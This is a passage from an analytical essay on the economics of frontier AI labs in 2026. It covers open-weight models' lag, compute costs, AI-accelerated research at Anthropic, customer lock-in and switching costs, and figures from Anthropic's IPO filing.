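It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so by its count the gap narrowed. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one general index and projected that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin had doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

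The gap seems to be narrowing, according to Mozilla's figures. The length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, a lag of 4.4 months would disappear in about eleven months. This forecast is as doubtful as the one for 3 December, because both extend a line through a few noisy points. *My picture of the present in AI* also notes that METR's older time-horizon test no longer contains enough hard tasks to measure the best models well.

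### What benchmark scores miss

Public benchmarks probably understate how far behind open models are, because developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight whose questions are secret.

The choice of comparison matters too. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A buyer who saw only the comparison with Opus 4.8 would conclude that Moonshot had overtaken Anthropic.

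In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported a more realistic test. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Both are closed models, so the test doesn't measure how far open-weight models lag, but it does show that models with equal benchmark scores can differ widely in the quality of their finished work. An open-weight model that matches last quarter's Claude on an index could therefore be much more than a quarter behind on office work, or somewhat less.

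Open models' lag may not matter for routine work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests and the labs the other 5%. The labs would then have to earn their premium on those few requests, though probably the most valuable ones.

### Whether a lead of a few months pays

*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) argues that a short lead can still be profitable if the lab keeps renewing it. OpenAI and Anthropic typically release a new model every eight weeks, about half the time open-weight models take to catch up, so customers who want the best model always have a reason to pay. On the OpenRouter marketplace, open-weight models' share of paid tokens rose from 32% in January 2026 to 70% in October. Closed models still took 72% of the money in October, when their average price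 was 6.2 times that of open-weight models, up from 4.3 times in January.

The premium per token for closed models roughly halved between January and October, even though the ratio of closed to open-weight prices rose. In January a million closed-model tokens cost $1.21 and a million open-weight tokens $0.28, a difference of 93 cents. By October the prices were $0.52 and $0.084, a difference of 44 cents. The difference is a better measure of pricing power than the ratio, because what a buyer will pay for a better model depends on the extra value it delivers, in dollars. Some of the fall probably comes from agents reusing more cached text. Tokens per task also rose, so the premium per task may have held up better.

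### Whether capital alone decides

If only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, few will compete at the frontier, whatever leaks out of the labs. Training is usually measured in arithmetic operations, and 10²⁶ has been a common threshold for the largest models. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

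As a rough calculation, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, which dozens of companies could raise. But Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The training run would be about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest serves customers, and some pays for the experiments researchers use to learn how to make the final run so cheap. A newcomer that can afford the run but not the experiments has to get the method from someone else.

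Kaplan's disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so Anthropic's largest could have used more compute, as a commenter on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out. Anthropic may also train more efficiently than its peers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes it does, although the company can't see their data, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

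Spending more on a single run doesn't guarantee a better model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes evidence from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability because Anthropic improved the reinforcement learning that followed. OpenAI's costly GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on the same index, while o3 scored 149. The test settings differed between models, so small gaps mean little, but this 12-point gap is larger than the 8 points between open-weight and closed models in Epoch AI's May estimate, which used a similar index.

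The number of firms at the frontier is also evidence against the idea that capital decides everything. In March 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* that two or perhaps three labs were forming an oligopoly, with the best models and the means to build the next ones. By the end of July, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, predicted five, six or seven, counting Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese developers. In October Meta introduced Muse Wonder, which Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, placed at the frontier beside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

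Chinese labs came close to the frontier without the best hardware. Grace Shao, a writer on Chinese AI who appeared on Kantrowitz's podcast, credits talent, specialisation, open-source collaboration and fierce competition at home. Meta used its money to reach the frontier, but Patience notes that it earns nothing directly from its closed model or the open one it released three days later, because it has no cloud business or corporate sales force.

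Corporate AI spending is much more concentrated than the ability to build a frontier model. Nicolas estimates that 86% of that spending goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 67% a year earlier. The gap can't come from the models alone, which suggests that a lab's position depends partly on sales, reputation and products.

### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have examined the labs' suppliers and investors more closely than the labs themselves. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 AI partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It warned that firms controlling chips, data or access to customers could use that control to hold back competitors. France's competition authority concluded the same year that newcomers face high barriers because they need computing power, data, skilled staff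 and a lot of money.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for a lab to change cloud supplier and for other developers to get computing power and engineers. Britain's competition authority reviewed the same three partnerships and closed each case without a full merger investigation.

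None of these reports found that one lab dominated the sale of models, but they describe an earlier market. The labs have since loosened their ties to single cloud companies, which makes exclusive deals less of a worry. The cost of entry is still a worry, since Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, by You's estimate.

### AI that speeds up AI research

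A lab could get further ahead of its rivals if its models helped build their successors. A better model would speed up the lab's research, which would produce a still better model, and so on. A rival using a weaker model would improve more slowly and fall further behind each year.

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

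METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that this makes researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

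Rivals can't simply buy the same help, because a lab may use models it doesn't sell. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's charts, picks out three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2.

How much the acceleration widens a lead depends on whether rivals speed up too. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, both labs have been improving by one point a month, and the leader's pace then doubles. If the rival's pace stays the same, the leader gains 24 points in a year and the rival gains 12, so the gap grows from 3 points to 15 and the lag from three months to seven and a half. If the rival's pace also doubles after three months, when it reaches the leader's starting level, the gap at the end of the year is 6 points and the lag is still three months.

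The measured lags look more like the second case. Epoch AI put the general lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025, at the start of the period in which METR estimates that Anthropic accelerated. If Anthropic had worked twice as fast for a year while its rivals' speed stayed the same, the lag should have grown to more than seven months. Epoch AI's average was four months in the first part of 2026, and Raschka found about three in December on a different index. Either the developers of open-weight models accelerated as well, or Anthropic accelerated less than METR's central estimate. The comparison covers only released models, so it would miss a growing lead in unreleased ones.

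METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This also implies that Anthropic thinks rivals could use some of its methods if they learned them, and any researcher who changes jobs can take those methods along.

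Faster researchers also need more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the chips stay the same, progress speeds up 1.46 times. Doubling progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much effective labour. Tadepalli expects that Anthropic increased its research computing as its researchers sped up, and on that basis estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is one input among several.

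If Tadepalli is right, AI-assisted research is less likely to let one lab pull far ahead of equally funded rivals. It would put poorly funded labs at a disadvantage, because a lab needs more chips to make use of its faster researchers. The likely outcome is a handful of rich labs close to one another in capability, with open-weight developers some months behind. The rich labs would still compete, and the prices they offer each other's customers would depend on how similar their models are.

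### Keeping the best models off the market

A lab with a narrow lead could protect it by not selling direct access to its best model. Most outside companies buy tokens through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. Kantrowitz argues that the labs might stop offering their newest models this way and use them only in their own products.

In his account, a lab's strategy depends on the size of its lead. A lab far ahead of everyone should sell its model at a high markup, and labs with equally good models should compete on products. A lab only slightly ahead has a reason to hold its model back, because its own products could then do things that competitors using last year's technology couldn't. Withholding the model would also make it harder for rivals to collect its answers for distillation.

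In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, Lambert (June 2026) predicts the "inevitable decay of API businesses" at the leading labs. He treats coding agents as the first large market where customers keep paying much more for a better model. If so, the labs have less need to make money from plain tokens, the part of their business most exposed to open-weight competition.

Kantrowitz concedes that withholding would probably destroy the labs' API revenue, which is a problem for companies preparing to sell shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea that same week, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands". So far the labs have acted consistently with that. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their top models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, by the token, and both have cut prices on those lines since September. Anthropic's three unreleased models don't show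 that it has changed course, because labs always finish models some time before they sell them.

Competition also makes it risky for a lab to withhold its best model. If Anthropic did so, developers who wanted plain tokens could buy them from OpenAI or Google, or run Kimi. Each lab would gain by selling when the others held back, so withholding works only if a lab has a lead that rivals can't match or products that earn more per scarce chip than token sales do.

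## What keeps customers from switching, and why labs sell applications

A lab whose model is a few months ahead can charge more only until a rival's model catches up. To keep charging more after that, the lab needs customers who stay even though another model would do the job as well. Economists use the term "switching cost" for what a customer would lose in money, time or risk by moving. A customer is locked in when that cost outweighs the benefit of leaving.

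### Changing a model and replacing an agent

A company that buys plain tokens can switch models by changing a name in its code. A routing service such as OpenRouter makes this easier, because one connection reaches more than 300 models. The company still has to test the new model, since its prompts may work better with the old one. Even the same open-weight model can differ between hosts in speed, reliability, context length and the handling of requests (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*). For a simple product, checking all this might take an engineer a few days.

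Replacing an agent takes more work. Suppose an insurer has used one for a year to handle claims. The agent searches an index of the insurer's documents and keeps notes on past cases. It has permission to read some databases and write to others, and it follows procedures that staff have corrected. Other software depends on its output, and the security department has approved it. A rival's agent could have an equally good model and still be unable to do the job on its first day, because it would have none of this.

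The cost of switching affects how much a lab can charge. Suppose a company pays a lab $1 million a year and a rival offers an equally good service for $800,000. If moving costs $50,000, the company recovers the money in three months. If moving costs $600,000, it needs three years, and few buyers expect today's prices to last that long. In that case, the lab can charge up to about $200,000 a year more than its rival without losing the customer.

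Lock-in doesn't guarantee a profit, because labs compete to sign customers up. If two labs each expect an extra $600,000 from a locked-in customer, both would be willing to give away nearly that much in early discounts. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* forecasts that labs and clouds will price low for about three years to get into companies' systems, and that by the fourth or fifth year, when the true costs become visible, customers will find it too hard to leave. The paper compares this to Google's search engine, which kept its users even though they could switch with one click.

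### Memory, documents and workflows

Narayanan and Kapur sort the ways labs keep customers into five groups. In the first, which they call embedding, the customer works inside the lab's product instead of using it now and then. The product accumulates memory, documents, custom instructions and tests, which stay behind when the customer leaves.

Narayanan and Kapur's strongest example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 to act more like a colleague than a tool. An agent that works with every team learns things about the company that nobody has written down. Unless the company can take that knowledge elsewhere, they write, it has a digital employee that it effectively cannot fire. In *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) argues that Claude Code has become part of customers' compliance procedures and build pipelines, the automated steps that test and release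 software. Replacing the underlying model would leave those procedures and pipelines in place.

Embedding is weaker where the labs don't control the data. Customer records, payrolls and accounts mostly sit in systems run by companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, which can limit what an outside agent sees. Much of what an agent accumulates is text, such as notes, instructions and scripts, which another agent could read if the customer can export it. Agents may also do part of the work of switching. OpenAI's coding agent, for example, adapted three models to a new chip in two months.

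### Plugins and marketplaces

An ecosystem keeps customers from switching when other companies build products for a platform, as they did for Windows. Each new product makes the platform more useful, and a customer who leaves loses all of those products.

OpenAI tried this with lawyers in September 2026, when it released Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 Astra with settings and tools for legal work, along with 26 ChatGPT plugins from legal software companies. Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*, notes that the announcement named only four of these companies: Harvey, iManage, Legora and Thomson Reuters.

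A plugin creates little lock-in if its maker offers the same thing to Anthropic's customers, which every software company has reason to do. The main labs share the Model Context Protocol, which makes this easier. Narayanan and Kapur think the labs' marketplaces so far have either failed, like OpenAI's GPT store, or been too limited to create lock-in, like Claude's plugins.

Labs could build a stronger ecosystem if they trained their models on customers' records and the improved models attracted more customers. Companies have mostly refused to allow this training, but Narayanan and Kapur point out that a lab needs only one willing customer in each industry to begin.

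### Contracts

Sellers of business software have long used multi-year agreements, prepaid credits and minimum spending to keep customers. Suppose a company commits to pay a lab $800,000 a year for three years, in return for usage that would cost $1 million a year at list prices. A year later, another lab offers the same usage and quality for $500,000 a year. Switching would add $500,000 a year to the company's costs, because it would still owe the first lab $800,000 a year.

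Anthropic's prospectus shows that it has little protection against customers leaving. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many contracts let customers cut usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has increasingly offered lower token rates to customers who sign multi-year contracts that they can't cancel and commit to a fixed minimum spend.

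These agreements are growing more slowly than the business. Revenue that customers had contracted for but Anthropic had not yet earned rose 28%, from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Quarterly revenue rose 47%. At the end of September, the contracted amount was less than one quarter's sales. Customers will probably spend more than they have promised, since they can buy more than the minimum. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes describes the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

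Buyers have good reason to avoid long commitments while models improve quickly. Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, says in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space". But a contract can also protect the buyer, because a fixed discount is worth more if prices rise. Forrester expected in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that Anthropic would end its partial subsidies once it answered to public shareholders, but competition has since pushed prices down.

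### Habit and trust

Customers can also stay with an agent because their employees have learned its quirks and may have lost practice at doing the work unaided. Sacra reports that Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and retraining that many people would be expensive. But losing a skill makes a company dependent on AI in general, not on one lab. Since people give most agents instructions in ordinary language, much of what they learn should carry over to another agent.

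Some users grow attached to a model's personality. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, users protested under the slogan #Keep4o until the company brought it back. This attachment also has a drawback for labs, because users were loyal to the old model and OpenAI had to keep running it.

Buyers of legal advice or strategy papers often can't judge the quality even after they receive the work. They rely on reputation, as they do with lawyers and consultants, so a cheaper rival gains less from an equally good product. Narayanan and Kapur call this idea more speculative than the rest. Reputation should matter least in coding, where tests show whether the work succeeded, and coding is where most business spending on AI goes.

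### Paying for results

The fifth source of lock-in is really a way to profit from the others. A lab could charge a fee for each customer complaint it resolves, or take a share of the money it saves a customer. OpenAI's Sarah Friar has said revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence".

Suppose resolving a complaint saves a company $5 and uses 10 cents of computing. A lab that sells tokens might collect 15 cents. If it charged $1 per resolved complaint instead, it would collect far more, and the customer would still be $4 better off. But a rival with an equally good model can undercut that fee just as it can undercut a token price, unless something else keeps the customer from leaving.

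Results are also hard to measure. A customer paying per complaint could combine several problems into one, and the seller could close complaints without solving them. Narayanan and Kapur think outcome pricing is unlikely soon for this reason, and because the labs don't know their customers' operations well enough.

Anthropic's Managed Agents, a beta service that runs customers' agents on Anthropic's systems, is only a small step beyond selling tokens. It charges for tokens plus 8 cents for each hour an agent is active, whether or not the job succeeds.

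### How often consumers switch

The best data on switching cover consumers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million Americans up to April 2026. Only 2.9% paid for a service from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, and nearly all of those paid $30 a month or less. Depending on the provider, between 20% and 45% of subscribers were still paying a year later, a lower share than for many other subscription products. More subscribers switched around major model releases.

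The economists then estimated from these records that people who value one lab's service tend to value the others' too, and that they care much more about having AI than about which company supplies it. Fewer subscribers now pay for several services at once, apparently because each can do most of what the others do. The economists conclude that labs will have little pricing power over consumers unless one lab's service becomes clearly better than the rest.

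The bank PNC was more optimistic, finding in its own data that AI subscriptions are "getting stickier" and last seven months on average, according to CBS News. The two sets of figures are closer than they seem. If subscribers leave at a steady monthly rate, an average stay of seven months means that about 16% remain after a year, while retention of 20% to 45% means an average stay of about 8 to 16 months. PNC's average may be too low if it includes people who are still subscribing, but both sets suggest that many subscribers leave within a year.

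Many people use several assistants instead of choosing one. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey whose respondents were unusually keen on technology, 170 active users used an average of 2.83 assistants each. About 31% of the Claude users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users, though only 45 respondents used Claude. ChatGPT's share of AI users worldwide fell from a majority earlier in 2026 to 46.4% in May, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Has a Loyalty Problem and Gemini Knows It* (2026).

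### How often businesses switch

There is less evidence about businesses, the customers the labs hope to lock in. By Ramp's count, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in paying business customers in April 2026, so OpenAI's early lead did not protect it. Sacra finds that companies often buy from both labs and move work between them as new releases change which lab's models are better.

On OpenRouter, where switching is easiest, the combined share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% of weekly tokens to about 33% in the year to mid-2026, according to a count that MBI Deep Dives quotes. Price cuts can move these buyers within weeks. In the week ending 18 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI cut prices by 80%, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on the marketplace by tokens and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter shows the fastest pace at which customers move, so it is a poor guide to how quickly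 a bank or an insurer would switch.

Some developers keep using the same model even though no contract requires it. *State of AI* found that some early users of a model stayed with it far longer than those who arrived later. The researchers think the model was the first to do a job these users needed, so they had no reason to look again. Li and colleagues also found that developers went on using older versions of open-weight models after newer ones appeared. Having software that already works seems to be enough to keep some customers from switching.

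The statistic most favourable to Anthropic is its net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much in total, counting those who left as spending nothing. This shows how quickly usage has grown, but not whether customers would stay if a rival did the work for less. Prices and models also changed so much during the year that the figure can't separate loyalty from growth.

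Anthropic's five biggest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so losing a few large accounts could hurt it. Starting in May, Microsoft cancelled most of its employees' Claude Code licences and steered its developers to its own GitHub Copilot, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Few other companies have a rival product of their own to switch to.

### Why the labs sell applications

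Customers who buy only tokens lose little by switching, so the labs have built products that are harder to leave. An application gives a lab a direct relationship with the user and a place to keep the user's work. It also lets the lab decide which model answers. In ChatGPT, for example, no outside router sends the easy requests to a cheaper seller.

Selling an application isn't enough by itself. ChatGPT has long earned most of OpenAI's revenue, and Egan and colleagues found that consumers leave it and its rivals easily. The labs therefore concentrate on products that reach into a company's daily work:

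- Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work on the customer's own code and in its testing systems.
- Office assistants handle documents, spreadsheets and recurring tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Claude Cowork with its chatbot, so that users can hand over long jobs and schedule repeated ones in one place.
- Deployment services send the lab's engineers to redesign a customer's processes. Anthropic and OpenAI have each started a joint venture for this, and MBI Deep Dives compares the work to consulting. Accounting firms do some of it too. PwC reports cutting one insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days with Claude.

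Deployment may do the most to keep customers from switching, because the engineers create workflows, permissions and stored documents that would be expensive to rebuild. It is also slow, and each customer needs its own team.

### Competing with their own customers

Each application puts the lab in competition with companies that buy its tokens. In law, Harvey and Legora sell software that runs on the labs' models. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) puts legal AI companies' combined valuations at $20 billion. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) names Harvey and Legora as customers that can build on the new model, but also offers the model directly to law firms. 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese report on the same conflict, describes the design company Canva as the latest to face a product from its own supplier.

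The lab has some advantages in these contests. It pays what its tokens cost to produce rather than their selling price, and it knows what its next model can do before its competitors do. 龙 adds that Anthropic weakened its Fable model on some cybersecurity tasks for safety reasons, but that labs don't have to apply such limits inside their own applications.

When a lab starts competing with its customers, they can move their spending to another lab. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. OpenAI also sells to lawyers, so Spellbook is still buying from a competitor.

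Other application companies are training their own models. Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and Harvey has begun similar work. SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed withdrawing its models from Cursor on 12 November, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). That gave Cursor another reason to train its own models. Application companies now have to plan for losing access to a model because of who owns the company.

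### How bundling works against the stand-alone labs

Microsoft and Google have an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic because most large companies already buy office software from them. Microsoft puts its Copilot assistant inside Microsoft 365, and Google puts Gemini inside Workspace. The assistant becomes part of a contract that the customer was going to renew anyway. It seems free to the customer, and the seller doesn't need to find a new budget or pass a new security review.

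Anthropic's standard business plan costs $20 a month per employee with annual billing, or $2.4 million a year for 10,000 employees. If a bundled assistant appears to be free, Claude has to save an employee who costs $60 an hour 20 more minutes a month than the bundled assistant does to justify its price. That is easy for a clearly better product but hard for one that is only slightly better, especially if the finance department can see the bill and not the minutes saved.

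Bundling works less well for AI than it did for older software. An extra copy of a spreadsheet program cost Microsoft almost nothing, whereas an agent uses computing each time it works. Microsoft introduced usage-based billing for Copilot Cowork, so it no longer seems free to its heaviest users. Cheaper models restore some of bundling's advantage. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a move to Microsoft's own models to save money. Patience reports that Google's Gemini agent for work chooses the model for the user. When office software makes that choice, the labs' brands matter less, and the bundle's seller can use whichever model costs it least.

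The labs can sell through these companies as well as compete with them. Anthropic supplies Copilot Cowork, and Claude works inside both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Anthropic can therefore reach customers it might not otherwise reach, but the office software company keeps the contract, the documents and the permissions, which make it hard for customers to switch.

### How companies keep the option to leave

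Businesses know about lock-in from earlier software, and their purchasing departments have begun to prepare for it. The simplest protection is a contract clause that lets the customer export documents, instructions, logs and the agent's memory in a usable form. Narayanan and Kapur expect experienced buyers to demand this before signing, and say competition authorities can easily spot contracts that trap customers. The clause has to name the agent's memory, since a company could otherwise get its files back without the notes that made the agent useful.

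Open protocols also reduce the work of switching. If an agent reaches the customer's databases through the Model Context Protocol, its replacement can use the same connections. The protocol doesn't carry over what the old agent learned, and the new one still needs permissions and testing.

A company can also put a layer of its own software between its work and the models. The layer holds the memory and procedures, and sends each task to whichever model suits it. *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) describes this routing as turning models into interchangeable commodities. However, somebody has to maintain the layer, and it may miss features that work best with one lab's model, such as the stored private reasoning that improved OpenAI's scores on puzzle games. The loss in performance on ordinary coding work should be small, because the best outside harnesses nearly match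 the labs' own.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella made the fullest case for this approach in a series of essays in mid-2026. He argues that a company using a lab's agent teaches the lab how the company works, and that the value would then go to whoever owns the system that learns. He says the labs trained on public data and reserve the right to learn from customers' usage, but forbid others to train on their models' answers. He advises each company to write its own private tests, keep its memory and the records of its agents' work, and do any further training inside its own secure systems, so that it would keep its accumulated experience if a model disappeared.

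Microsoft's other businesses would gain if models became interchangeable. MBI Deep Dives calls this an old strategy of making a neighbouring product cheap so that customers have more to spend on everything around it, but still thinks Nadella's advice serves a large company's interests better than the labs' own offers do. Egan and colleagues note that labs generally don't train on business customers' data, so Nadella's fear about learning goes further than current practice supports. But terms can change, and a company that has kept its own records has less to lose if they do.

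Following the advice with Microsoft's products would also make a company dependent on Microsoft. Its memory, permissions and workflows would be in Microsoft's systems, and by the insurer's calculation those cost $600,000 to move, compared with $50,000 for the model. Keeping them in open formats, on systems that another cloud could run, would protect the company from both kinds of dependence, but few companies have the engineers to build that themselves.

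## What the labs' accounts show

If good models and loyal customers are valuable to a lab, they should eventually increase its profits. Outsiders have been able to check one lab's accounts since 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. The prospectus gave figures up to the end of June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, and later ones updated the company's commitments and gave a price range for the shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the interim figures are unaudited.

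### The first half of 2026

| Line | Billions of dollars | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | Sales of tokens and subscriptions, January to June |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.4 | Mainly the computing that answers customers' requests |
| Gross profit | 13.9 | Revenue minus the cost of serving |
| Research and development | 9.7 | Experiments, training runs and researchers' pay |
| Other operating costs | 4.8 | The remainder, such as sales and administration |
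| Operating loss | 0.7 | What the business lost before financing items |

The lines don't add up exactly because of rounding.

R&D World charts the $9.7 billion in Anthropic's filing as the company's entire research and development expense, so it must include salaries as well as computing. Kahn describes all of it as computing and infrastructure for research. That can't be right, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller figure for all of Anthropic's computing, including what it used for customers.

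Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill went on serving customers. Subtracting the $2.4 billion cost of serving them leaves about $6.5 billion, most of it for research. The other $3 billion or so of the research budget would then have paid for staff and other non-computing costs.

### What the 85% margin measures

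Anthropic kept $13.9 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue after paying to serve its customers, a gross margin on tokens of 85%. Palazzolo gives the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Kahn reports that serving costs rose 135% in a year in which revenue grew fourteenfold, which implies that the margin was only about 12% in the first half of 2025.

The published margin depends on how Anthropic divides its computing bill. A lab can use the same chips for customers in the daytime and for experiments at night, and its accountants have to decide which activity to charge for the spare hours. If a third of the remaining $6.5 billion was standby capacity for busy periods, the margin would be 72%. If customers' payments had to cover all of Anthropic's computing, including research, it would be 45%. That is close to the gross margin of about 44% that PitchBook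 estimated from computing data for the second quarter, before the filing, which was roughly half the published one.

Even at 72%, customers were paying more than three times what their tokens cost to produce. Anthropic's prices were therefore far above marginal cost, so the strict form of the commodity prediction was wrong about Anthropic in mid-2026. The milder form, in which labs keep a good gross margin but earn no economic profit, could still be right, because the $13.9 billion had to pay for research. We also can't tell from the margin why customers paid so much, since a better model, reluctance to switch and the shortage of chips would all raise it.

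### The third quarter

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, billions | $4.7 | $11.6 | $17.0 |
| All computing and infrastructure, billions | About $3.4 | $5.6 | $9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | About $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | Loss of $1.7 billion | Profit of $974 million | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to two items. One of them is the $5.0 billion of computing it bought under short-term commitments, about half the quarter's computing bill. It says that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, but doesn't say how much more. If it cost 50% more, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion that quarter.

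The other item was a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. The charge involved no cash and was unrelated to selling tokens. Without it, the quarter shows an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) had forecast a profit of more than $1 billion. Although the company reported a loss, that forecast looks about right once the charge is excluded.

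*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's preferred measure, an adjusted margin, at 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. The adjustment leaves out the donations and about $1.1 billion that Anthropic paid its staff in shares. Without the shares, staff would want cash instead, so $1.4 billion is a better measure of what the business earned.

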